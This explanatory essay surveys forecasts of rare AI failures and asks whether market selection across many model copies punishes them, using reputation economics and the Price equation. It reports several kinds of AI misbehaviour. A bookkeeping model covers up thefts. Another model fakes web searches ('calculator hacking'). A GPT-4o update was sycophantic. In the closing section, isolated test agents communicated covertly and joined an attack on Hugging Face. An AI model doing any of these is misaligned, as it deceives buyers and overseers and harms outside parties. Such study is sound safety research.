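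Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. This is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability of failure on query i. Of the quantities they forecast, this is the closest to a count of failures across a fleet. It can be high even when no single query is likely to cause a failure.

To test the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The new method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72%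 for the simpler one. When 1,000 queries were used to forecast the chance of at least one failure in deployments of up to 500,000 queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

On the questions about power and shutdown, the average error in the predicted highest probability was 0.05. It rose to 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the test had made the bad option the more likely one, which are the cases where a developer would need a forecast.

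These results cover deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but checking this directly would be too expensive. An average error of more than one order of magnitude is also large for estimating sales lost to failures, though it may be small enough for deciding whether to look for a fix.

### Failures of a kind the test did not include

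Schwarzer and Niekum analysed mathematically where the errors in these forecasts come from. One source of error depends only on the number of scores used to fit the line and on how much larger the deployment is than the test. With ten scores, it usually makes the forecast too high, which is the safer direction. Another source is curvature in the tail, which can make the forecast too high or too low.

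The forecast can be dangerously low when the deployment includes a rare, high-risk kind of query that the test happened to miss. The ten highest test scores then all come from ordinary queries, and the line is fitted only to those. In one example from the password experiment, the forecast implied a probability of about 35% that the most dangerous prompt would extract the password, but the actual probability was about 93%.

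The researchers built this problem into a second experiment, in which a program had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps, and the others had none. The test set contained 0.15 trap layouts on average, and the deployment set contained about three. The test set therefore had about an 86% chance of containing no trap layouts, while the deployment set had a roughly 95% chance of containing at least one. A test of a bookkeeping model on ordinary accounts would have the same problem, since even its riskiest queries might involve only careless errors, not theft.

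Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast, using the forecast error as a training signal. At first this often made models more predictable by making them worse, so the researchers blocked any change that would increase a task's risk. In the password game, the training reduced the squared forecast error for the worst prompt about sixtyfold. The experiments are small, and the researchers designed the rare failures themselves, so it is unclear how well the training would work on failures that arise naturally.

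### Simulating a deployment before release

At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues take a more direct approach. They draw a random sample of conversations between users and an existing model and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next response, and an automated grader labels any misbehaviour. The share of responses with a given label is the forecast rate of that misbehaviour in the new model. After release, the same grader measures the actual rate. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

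Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When a rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types of misbehaviour that OpenAI also measures with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

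A harder baseline to beat assumes that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this baseline on 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour, and was not significantly better overall. It did better on the types whose rate had changed by at least half, where it was more accurate on 8 of 11.

The simulation's worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real technical environments. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

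These samples are too small to detect much rarer failures. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any unknown kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times. With about 700,000 responses, this gives a detection limit of roughly one in 35,000. At a billion responses a day, a behaviour just below the limit would occur more than 28,000 times daily. The researchers also point out that a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. The chance that it appears even once is about 9.5%.

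The sample also leaves out much of the work in which a copy doing bookkeeping would encounter its trigger. It covers ChatGPT conversations but excludes business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files. In a separate study of OpenAI employees' coding sessions, another model imitated the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, a model asked to pick out the real session did little better than chance.

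Companies that build on these models may run far smaller simulations. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the bank Nubank screens its customer-service agents in batches of 100 simulated runs, which helped its engineers catch faulty tool calls before they reached customers. But a failure as common as calculator hacking, at 35 per 100,000, would have about a 3.5% chance of appearing in such a batch.

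### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Angell and colleagues make rare failures more common, then correct their estimates for the change. They alter a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, collect harmful responses from it, and weight each response by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular response, that response counts for one hundredth. This technique, *importance sampling*, gave estimates that matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

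Testing a model with one response per request can miss harmful behaviour that appears under repeated sampling. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely response to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it had complied at least once with 74% of them. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 1.6% and 63.9%. Two models that look equally safe in a short test can therefore differ in use.

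The method requires access to the weights, so outside testers cannot apply it to most commercial models. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the highest risk among unseen queries, with good results. But they randomly divided reworded versions of the same requests between the queries used to make the prediction and those used to test it, so they did not test the method on new kinds of situation.

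In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of extreme behaviour using only a model's responses. They start with random prompts, keep the 10% that produce the most extreme behaviour, make small changes to those prompts and select again. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. They estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, would write at least 20,000 tokens in response to about 1 in 3,000 of their prompts. This took 3,700 calls to the model. Ordinary sampling would have found about one such response in the same number of calls.

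The prompts in that study were artificial strings of tokens, generated with the help of another model's vocabulary. When the researchers used a different model's vocabulary, some estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated probability of extreme repetition was 5% with one source of prompts and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that their figures can be used to compare models under the same conditions, but not as rates for actual use.

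Even with a fixed set of inputs, the smallest probabilities are difficult to estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and estimated the probability as zero. A method that recombines parts of the model's internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Which error is worse depends on how the estimate is used. At a billion queries a day, a failure with a probability of one in 100 million would occur about ten times a day, and an estimate of zero would miss all of them.

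### When use differs from the test

All these estimates depend on their inputs. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They leave changes in that distribution to later work, but mention that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new uses for it as it improves.

The resulting errors seem modest for fairly common misbehaviour and gradual changes in use. When Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI conversations. But these were all chats, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

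Errors can be much larger when a trigger is concentrated in a few jobs. Suppose a developer tests its model on work that matches the concentrated fleet, in which 1,000 of a million copies each meet 100 triggers a year. If the sensitive industry then adopts the model more and runs 10,000 of the million copies, the total rises from 100,000 triggers a year to a million. A developer that had measured the rate separately for each job could correct for this by updating the number of copies in each.

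A developer can't make this correction for a job that doesn't exist yet. Before December, the developer of the delayed fleet has no conversations in which a copy could approve a payment. It can stage the situation to estimate how often the model fails, but not how often the situation will arise. A staged test may also change the model's behaviour. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of sessions from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations.

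## Whether more events mean stronger selection

Selection between model lines depends on the fraction of its business that each line loses. A developer that correctly forecasts that its million bookkeeping copies will cover up 1,000 thefts next year still can't tell from that number how much business it will lose. Losing 1,000 customers would badly hurt a developer with 2,000 but hardly affect one with a million.

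### How the number of copies cancels out

Suppose each buyer runs one copy, and only the buyer who suffers a failure reacts to it. A fleet of N copies has N × r × q failures a year, where r is the trigger rate and q the failure probability. If every failure costs the developer one customer, it costs 1/N of the business. The fraction of business lost in a year is therefore

N × r × q × (1/N) = r × q.

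With r = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the developer loses 0.1% of its customers a year, which is one customer from a fleet of 1,000 and 1,000 customers from a fleet of a million. A fleet ten times larger has ten times the failures, but each loses the developer a tenth as large a share of its customers. Rarity therefore still dilutes selection in the same way as in the biologists' φs.

Economists have had much the same argument about firms. Many long assumed that larger firms are more trustworthy because they have more to lose from a bad reputation. Iacobucci (2012), in *Reputational Economies of Scale, with Application to Law Firms*, objected that a firm that sells more also has more to gain from cheating, so size makes firms more trustworthy only in some circumstances. Klerman (2018), in *Reputational Economies of Scale*, sets out this objection in a short calculation, then argues against it.

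The calculation builds on a 1981 model by the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler. Buyers discover a product's quality only after paying for it. A high-quality unit costs c to make and a low-quality unit costs nothing. A firm sells n units per period at price P, and the interest rate is i. If the firm is honest, it earns n(P − c) in every period, which is worth n(P − c)/i today. If it cheats, it collects nP once and then loses all its buyers, which is worth nP/(1 + i). Honesty pays if

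n(P − c)/i ≥ nP/(1 + i),

which simplifies to P ≥ (1 + i)c. At an interest rate of 5%, the price has to be at least 5% above cost, however many units the firm sells. Doubling n doubles both sides, and as Klerman puts it, "the 2s cancel each other out". Rasmusen (2016), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, gets the same result when low quality also costs something to produce.

The cancellation in the bookkeeping example depends on each buyer running one copy. Suppose each buyer runs 100 copies and drops the model after a failure in any of them. The chance that a buyer has at least one failure in a year is 1 − e^(−100rq), or about 9.5%, so the developer loses about 9.5% of its business a year instead of 0.1%. This figure depends on the number of copies per buyer but still not on the size of the fleet. It may also be too high, since a buyer with 100 copies might tolerate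 a single failure among them. Rasmusen describes a related result by the economists Dana and Spier, who found that a firm may benefit from selling its products in bundles, because buyers who receive several at once are better at monitoring quality.

### Failures that rivals share

A line that loses buyers does not necessarily lose ground, because its rivals may be losing them just as fast. The *Price equation*, named after the population geneticist George Price, makes this precise. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it as an exact division of the change in a trait's average value into two parts:

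Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

For model lines, z can be a line's failure probability and w the factor by which its business grows in a year, so w is 0.99 for a line that shrinks by 1%. A bar and E both mean an average over all lines, weighted by market share. The first part, the covariance Cov(w, z), is the effect of selection. It is negative if lines that fail more often tend to grow more slowly, positive if they tend to grow faster, and zero if the two are unrelated. The second part covers everything else that changes the average, including a developer retraining its model so that z differs between versions. If no line's z changes, only the covariance remains, and *The Price equation program* (2018) notes that biologists have widely used this shorter form to study natural selection.

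Suppose two lines, A and B, each have half the market, and every buyer who leaves one moves to the other. A hides one theft in a hundred and B hides none. With r = 0.1, A loses 0.1% of its buyers to B in a year, so w is 0.999 for A and 1.001 for B. The covariance is

½ × (0.999 − 1) × 0.01 + ½ × (1.001 − 1) × 0 = −0.000005.

A's share falls from 50% to 49.95%, and the average failure probability in the market falls from 0.5% to 0.4995%. If B hid 0.9% of thefts, A's share would fall only to 49.995%, because B would lose nearly as many buyers to A as it gained. If B also hid 1%, the lines would exchange equal numbers of buyers and the covariance would be zero, even if both fleets were a thousand times larger and their failures were widely reported.

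The covariance can also disappear when the lines differ, if buyers can't tell which model was responsible. A firm that reads about an AI bookkeeper hiding a theft may decide to distrust all AI bookkeepers. The market then shrinks, but no line gains on another. *The benefit of collective reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2019) analyses a similar problem, in which two firms sell under one brand and consumers can't distinguish them. In the model, each firm has a long-run incentive to free-ride on the other's investment in quality, because its own investment does less for its reputation when it shares a brand. In the short run, however, sharing a brand reduces the temptation to exploit a good reputation by letting quality slip.

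Some critics have dismissed the Price equation as a tautology. The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and the writer Roger Highfield complain that people mistake it for a model of whatever they are studying. Frank agrees that it is only an identity, but he finds it useful because it separates selection from all other causes of change. No one can use it to work out how many buyers will leave after a failure, which is the number the many-copies reply is about.

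### When other buyers react

The reply is strongest if a failure drives away buyers who did not suffer it. This *spillover* is easy to add to the earlier calculation. The result is an illustration, and none of its numbers come from data.

Each buyer again runs one copy. Let d be the chance that a buyer who suffers a failure leaves. Let v be the chance that a failure becomes publicly known and somebody traces it to the model, and let g be the fraction of the other buyers who leave after each known failure. The N × r × q failures in a year directly cost the developer a fraction r × q × d of its business. N × r × q × v of them become known, and each of those costs a further fraction g. The total fraction lost in a year is about

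r × q × (d + N × v × g).

N cancels in the first term but not in the second, because a known failure drives away a fraction of all customers, rather than just one.

Suppose r is 0.1 and q is 0.01, as before, and every affected buyer leaves (d = 1). Suppose also that one failure in a hundred becomes known (v = 0.01), and that each known failure drives away one in a thousand of the other buyers (g = 0.001).

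| Copies | Failures a year | Known failures a year | Direct loss | Spillover loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 1% |

The two losses are equal when N = d/(v × g), which is 100,000 here. Well below that size, nearly all the selection comes from the affected buyers. At a million copies, more than 90% of it comes from buyers who only heard about a failure. In much larger fleets, the formula overstates the loss somewhat because it can count the same departing buyer more than once.

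More copies can make up for rarity in the spillover term. If thefts were ten times rarer, a million copies would have the same spillover loss as 100,000 copies have at the original rate, 0.1% a year. The direct loss would fall to 0.01% regardless of the number of copies.

The result is very sensitive to v and g. If only one failure in 10,000 became known, the spillover loss at a million copies would fall from 1% to 0.01%, which is a tenth of the direct loss. If the thieving managers chose the software, g would be negative, because news of a cover-up would bring the line new customers.

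### Limits on publicity

The spillover term grows with N only if every additional known failure drives away as many buyers as the last. This is doubtful when there are many failures, since journalists and readers lose interest. Suppose newspapers report at most five cover-ups a year for any one model, and buyers hear of no others. Ignoring random variation from year to year, a fleet with r = 0.1, q = 0.01 and v = 0.01 reaches this limit at 500,000 copies. Above that size, the spillover loss stays at 0.5% a year.

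Such a limit can make selection weaker as fleets grow. Suppose two lines are the same size, but one hides 1% of thefts and the other 2%. With 250,000 copies each, the first has 2.5 known failures a year and the second has five, so their spillover losses are 0.25% and 0.5%. With a million copies each, they would have ten and twenty known failures, but the newspapers would report only five for each. Both would then lose 0.5%, so spillover would no longer favour the better line. If the newspapers instead had a fixed number of stories for the whole industry and chose cases at random, the worse line would still get two thirds of the bad press, but adding copies to both fleets would not increase that share.

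### Counting failures or judging rates

A second problem is that a large line can have more known failures than a small one even if it behaves better. Suppose a line with a million copies hides 1% of thefts, while a rival with 10,000 copies hides 5%. With the table's values of d, v and g, the large line has ten known failures a year and loses 1.1% of its business, while the small line has one every two years and loses 0.55%. The worse model gains market share relative to the better one because buyers react to the number of bad stories rather than the failure rate.

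More careful buyers would consider the size of the fleet. They would treat ten known failures among a million copies as no worse than one among 100,000, so each failure in the larger fleet would drive away a tenth as many buyers. In that case g is inversely proportional to N, so N × v × g stays constant and the spillover term doesn't depend on the number of copies either.

Fully informed buyers would also pay only a limited amount to avoid hidden thefts. A firm that runs a copy with r = 0.1 and q = 0.01 has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hidden theft each year. If a hidden theft costs the firm $200,000 on average, avoiding this risk is worth about $200 a year. A buyer who thinks only about expected cost would therefore pay at most about $200 a year extra for a rival that never hides thefts, however many copies were running.

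Large fleets still help such buyers, because they make the failure rate easier to estimate. Klerman gives the example of a firm that makes ten products, one of which is defective. Its customers can't be sure that it has poor quality control, since even a careful firm can be unlucky. If the firm makes a million products and 100,000 are defective, they can be sure. Similarly, if a bookkeeping model hides 1% of the thefts it encounters, a fleet of 1,000 copies has about a 37% chance of hiding none in a given year, and so of looking the same as an honest fleet. A fleet of a million will hide about 1,000, give or take 32. To estimate the rate, somebody still has to discover these cases and divide their number by the number of thefts the copies encountered.

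### What economic models of reputation add

Klerman's answer to the cancellation argument is that cheating often goes unnoticed at first, and that a firm with more sales gets caught sooner. Let ρ be the chance that the low quality of any one unit comes to light. The chance that at least one of n units gives the firm away in a given period is then

s = 1 − (1 − ρ)^n.

In his model, all buyers leave as soon as one bad unit is discovered. The lowest price at which honesty pays becomes c(1 + i/s). This price falls as n increases, so a larger firm can charge less and still have a reason to stay honest. It may eventually drive smaller competitors out of the market.

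In the bookkeeping example, a copy has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a known failure in a year (r × q × v). If we use this chance as ρ in Klerman's model, with an interest rate of 5%, a developer with 1,000 copies has about a 1% chance of exposure each year, and honesty is profitable only if the price is at least about six times the cost of good conduct. With 100,000 copies, the chance is 63% and the price need only be 8% above cost. With a million copies, exposure is almost certain and the price need only be 5% above cost, the same as if buyers always noticed. Klerman's model therefore supports the many-copies reply up to a few hundred thousand copies, beyond which adding more makes almost no difference.

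Klerman admits that it is unrealistic for every buyer to learn of a single bad unit. He expects a more realistic account to favour large firms even more, because the media are more likely to report defects that affect many consumers. He also assumes that an honest firm never makes a bad unit by accident, which matters more for AI models. If every model sometimes hides a theft, and buyers leave after the first known case, a large enough fleet will almost certainly be exposed whether it hides 0.1% of thefts or 1%. With ten million copies, the chance is above 99.9% in both cases.

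Cai and Obara (2009), in *Firm Reputation and Horizontal Integration*, study what happens when firms serving separate markets merge. They agree that size alone doesn't change a firm's incentives if its profits from honesty and from cheating scale up together. A merger does change them, because customers know that one management now makes the decisions for every branch. If the merged firm appears to have cheated in one market, customers in all of them will leave.

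This is a good argument for spillover between users of an AI model. Copies of a model share all their weights, whereas branches of a restaurant chain share management but have different cooks. A firm that hears that another firm's copy hid a theft therefore has strong reason to suspect its own copy. It has less reason if the other firm's system prompt told that copy to obey the manager in everything.

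Cai and Obara also show how a firm's size can weaken its incentive to be honest. Customers in their model judge the merged firm by the average of noisy quality reports from all its markets. With 100 markets and independent errors, the random error in the average is a tenth of the error in a single market's report. If the firm cheats everywhere, the average falls by the full amount, which is ten times easier to distinguish from noise than it would be in one market. If it cheats in only one market, the average falls by a hundredth of that amount, which is ten times harder to distinguish. A model that keeps good accounts and fails only when the manager is a thief is more like the second case. Its average rating will hardly change, so buyers who rely on such ratings will learn little even from a million copies.

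*Is Bigger Better* (Fishman and Rob, 2005) models a market in which reputation spreads by word of mouth. Consumers tell newcomers which firm they bought from and how long it has gone without a bad period. A firm with a long good record gradually attracts more customers, but after one bad period it loses all the customers it gained through referrals and has to start again. Larger firms have more to lose, so they invest more in quality.

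This supports the idea that other buyers react, but in this model all the units a firm makes in one period have the same quality. A bad period disappoints every customer at once, so the model doesn't cover 1,000 failures scattered among a million copies. Fishman and Rob also cite a study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu, which found that a seller's sales grew significantly more slowly after the first negative rating. That is evidence of spillover from a first failure, but the loss would keep growing with N only if the thousandth failure did about as much harm as the first.

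People may also speak worse of large companies whatever those companies do. The American Marketing Association's *Why Do Small Brands Get Better Reviews* (2026) reports that consumers feel less empathy for large companies, which makes word of mouth about them more negative. It recommends answering reviews in a warm and personal way. If this applies to AI developers, part of the spillover loss is due to their size, and they could reduce it without changing how their models behave.

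The economists' firms all choose whether to provide good quality, and fear of losing buyers influences that choice. A developer, however, may not know that its bookkeeping model would help a thief. Buyers who leave still reduce that line's share, but the threat of their leaving can't influence the developer's decisions about a behaviour it doesn't know of. At most, the threat gives the developer a reason to look for such behaviours.

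### Strong selection and reliable selection

Running more copies can make the result of selection depend less on luck, even when it doesn't make selection stronger. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, explains this effect in organisms. Luck averages out less well when individuals' fortunes are correlated. If the correlation between any two individuals is ρ, a large group averages out luck only about as well as 1/ρ independent individuals would.

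The direct loss from hidden thefts fits the independent case. In a fleet of 1,000 copies, it averages 0.1% a year with a standard deviation of 0.1%, so in some years it is zero and in others 0.2% or more. In a fleet of a million, the average is the same but the standard deviation is only about 0.003%. Selection in the larger fleet is therefore just as weak, but it hardly varies from year to year.

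By contrast, a delayed release or a rival's price cut affects all of a line's buyers together. If such events gave the commercial results of any two copies a correlation of just 0.01, luck would average out no better over a million copies than over 100 independent ones.

Frank explains that when random changes in average success are much larger than any expected advantage, a type's chance of eventually taking over is close to its current share. A model line with 30% of the market would then have about a 30% chance of ending up with all of it, regardless of how it behaved when it discovered a theft.

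Suppose price, capability and timing cause the difference in annual growth between two lines to vary with a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, and hidden thefts give the more honest line an advantage of one point a year. If the variation is normally distributed and independent from year to year, the more honest line has a 54% chance of outgrowing the other in a given year and a 62% chance over ten years. Its accumulated advantage would take a century to equal one standard deviation of the accumulated variation. If spillover is negligible and the advantage is only 0.1 points a year, the chance over ten years is 51%.

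With so few lines, failure and growth can also be associated by chance. The covariance in the Price equation measures any association between the two, whether or not the failures caused it. If thousands of lines were competing, differences in price and capability between honest and dishonest ones would mostly average out, but among four lines, the most honest could easily also be the most expensive. If honesty and price are unrelated, the correlation between them in a sample of k lines has a standard deviation of about 1/√(k − 1), which is 0.03 for a thousand lines but 0.58 for four, however many copies each of the four fleets contains.

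Frank remarks that in economics, relative success means market share, and that there seems to be little economic theory about risk and uncertainty in market share. The reputation models discussed above mostly explain when a firm will choose to be honest. They do not show how often the more honest of a few firms will come out ahead when luck affects all of a firm's customers together.

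## Events that reach many copies at once

When one bookkeeping copy discovers a theft, the chance that a copy at another firm will discover one that day doesn't change. But a war, a market crash or a faulty software update can put nearly every copy in an unusual situation at once. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. The calculations so far have mostly assumed *independent exposure*, in which copies meet rare triggers separately. Under *common exposure*, a single outside event puts many copies in the rare situation together. The many-copies reply works only for independent exposure, because a larger fleet encounters more thefts but not more wars.

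### Rare for each copy or rare for the world

Suppose a trigger occurs once a decade on average, and a model version has a *service life*, the time between its release and its withdrawal, of 174 days. If the copies encounter the trigger independently, each encounters it 0.0476 times on average during its service life, and a million copies together encounter it about 48,000 times. If the trigger is instead a single event that reaches every copy at once, the chance that it happens at all in those 174 days is 1 − e^(−0.0476), or about 4.7%.

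The expected number of triggers is the same in both cases, because a 4.7% chance of reaching a million copies also averages about 48,000. But under common exposure, a fleet almost always encounters no triggers and occasionally encounters a million.

| | Independent exposure | Common exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected triggers among a million copies | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| Chance of at least one trigger | almost 100% | 4.7% |
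| Chance of at least one trigger with ten million copies | almost 100% | 4.7% |

A service life of 174 days is realistic. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and has scheduled its retirement from ChatGPT for 14 October, 174 days later. The four OpenAI deployments that Williams and colleagues studied all fell between August 2025 and March 2026, so a version may be the newest for only a couple of months. Developers can keep older versions available to businesses for longer, but this doesn't change the result much. The chance that a version is in service during a once-a-decade event is 9.5% if it lasts a year and 26% if it lasts three.

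If a new version replaces the old one every 174 days, there are about 21 versions in a decade. When the event finally happens, buyers see how one version handles it and learn little about the previous twenty.

Many situations fall between these two types of exposure. Suppose managers steal more in recessions, which occur one year in ten, so that the trigger rate is 0.05 per copy-year in normal years and 0.55 in recession years. The average is still 0.1, but a million copies encounter 50,000 thefts in a normal year and 550,000 in a recession year. The standard deviation of the yearly total is about 150,000, compared with 316 if the rate never changed.

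Rare events also come in many kinds. If a hundred different kinds each occur once a decade, a version in service for 174 days will meet about five events on average, and has a 99% chance of meeting at least one. This supports the many-copies reply if one disposition determines how the model behaves in all of them. If the model handles a bank run and an earthquake for unrelated reasons, each event provides evidence only about how the model handles that kind of event.

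### How many independent copies a fleet is worth

Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, discuss a mother that lays two eggs in places that flood half the time. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, each egg's survival has a variance of 0.25. Two eggs in one nest survive or die together, so their average also has a variance of 0.25, and someone estimating the risk of flooding learns no more from both eggs than from one. If the eggs are in separate nests that flood independently, the variance of the average falls to 0.125.

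The same reasoning applies to any number of copies. Let σ² be the variance of one copy's result and ρ the correlation between the results of two different copies. The average over n copies then has a variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Only the second term shrinks as the fleet grows. The *effective number of copies* is the number of independent copies whose average would have the same variance. It equals n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which never exceeds the limit of 1/ρ given earlier.

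| Copies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.0001 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 50 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 99 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,901 | 100 | 10 |

With a correlation of 0.01, nearly all the value of a million copies comes from the first 10,000.

The biological version of this result comes from Frank and Slatkin (1990), in *Evolution in a variable environment*. They split the variance in a genetic type's success into how much individuals' success varies and how correlated it is between them, which let them treat several older models as cases of one theory. They define ρ as the correlation between two individuals drawn at random from the type, possibly the same one twice, so the variance of the type's average success is ρσ². Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, always draws two different individuals, as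 in the formula above. For a million copies, the two definitions give almost the same correlation unless it is very small.

The variance formula is ordinary statistics and needs no biology. It applies to copies of an AI model as long as their results are about equally variable and ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. Frank and Slatkin's conclusions about evolution require more. In Starrfelt and Kokko's version of the model, the organisms reproduce without sex, generations don't overlap, the population's average success stays close to one, and fluctuations are small enough to ignore all but their mean and variance. Under such conditions, Schreiber finds that a type's long-term success is approximately

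μ − ρσ²/2 − (1 − ρ)σ²/N,

where μ is its mean success and N the size of the population. Correlated bad luck therefore reduces long-term success, however large the population is, while uncorrelated bad luck hardly matters in a large one. With N at one million, the correlated part is the larger of the two once ρ exceeds about two in a million.

A type can spread its risk if its members respond differently to the same conditions. Schreiber compares a plant-like organism that always specialises in wet years with one whose offspring are a mixture of wet and dry specialists. The mixture does slightly worse on average, and in a population of 500 it wins only if the correlation between the conditions two individuals experience is above about 0.4. Copies of an AI model cannot easily spread risk this way because they all have the same weights. Frank makes a similar point about investors, whose shared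 strategy usually does worse in the long run if their returns are highly correlated.

### How alike copies behave in the same crisis

Common exposure doesn't mean that every copy will fail. Copies with identical weights in identical contexts have the same probability of failing, but each may still draw its response separately. The correlation between them depends on how much that probability differs from one crisis to another. If the failure probability q varies between crises around an average q̄, the correlation between any two copies' failures is

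ρ = Var(q)/[q̄(1 − q̄)].

Suppose three models each fail 1% of the time on average. Each copy of Model A has a 1% chance of failing in every crisis, so ρ is zero, and a million copies produce about 10,000 failures each time. Each copy of Model B has a 10% chance of failing in one crisis out of ten and never fails in the others. Its ρ is about 0.09, so a fleet of any size is equivalent to at most 11 independent copies. Model C always fails in one crisis out of a hundred and never in the rest. Its ρ is one, so an observer learns no more from a million copies than from one. If a million copies got through a crisis without a failure, that would almost completely rule out Model A, but not Models B and C, which have no failures in most crises.

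Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether a model tends to get particular questions right or wrong together. Ali detected no such pattern in answers drawn independently from one model. The pattern appeared when all the questions in one pass through the test shared a random seed (the number that starts the random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. So even a shared prompt can link results that would otherwise be independent.

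Even without a crisis, a developer can affect every copy at once by changing the weights or the system prompt for everyone. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o much more flattering to its users, and withdrew it within days. Users noticed the flattery because it appeared in ordinary conversations. An update that changed only what the model does when it finds a thief would reach every copy just as quickly, but users wouldn't see the change until a copy found one.

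### Errors that rival models share

Common exposure helps buyers by testing competing models under the same conditions. But as the Price equation showed, no line gains on another if they all fail alike.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models from Meta agreed on 97% of such questions in one collection of tests. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87%. More accurate models had more correlated errors, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. Competition to build better models may therefore leave buyers with fewer real alternatives when the best ones fail.

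*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports something similar for legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions. Because the models differed, a market could in principle have rewarded the ones that were right, but someone who saw only their answers could not reliably identify them.

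These percentages can exaggerate how much models fail together. Suppose two models each answer a question five times, so that there are 25 ways to pair an answer from one with an answer from the other. One model is wrong three times, the other four times, and all seven wrong answers are the same. The models agree in all 12 pairings where both are wrong, so their agreement is 100%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which divides the number of pairings with the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one model is wrong. In this example, that is 12 out of 23, or 52%. Because some questions have one very tempting wrong option, the study then compares each pair's result with the result expected from the two models' error rates and the wrong answers other models chose.

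The format of a test can also create correlations. Ali tested 24 models and found that the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. When he rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter and not the content. It also depended on one very small model. Little remained after he corrected for this. He looked for groups of questions that models get right or wrong together, not for agreement on a particular wrong answer, so his result doesn't contradict the other studies. All four studies use questions with fixed answers, which models get wrong fairly often. The results give a reason to expect that rival models will sometimes fail together in a crisis, but no estimate of how often.

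### Hundreds of agents in one incident

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing these copies and had not sold them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test measured the agents' hacking ability with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. An internal research model carried out most of the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, estimates in a summary of their work that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

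The full report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models and carried out the investigation with the research group Redwood Research. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined.

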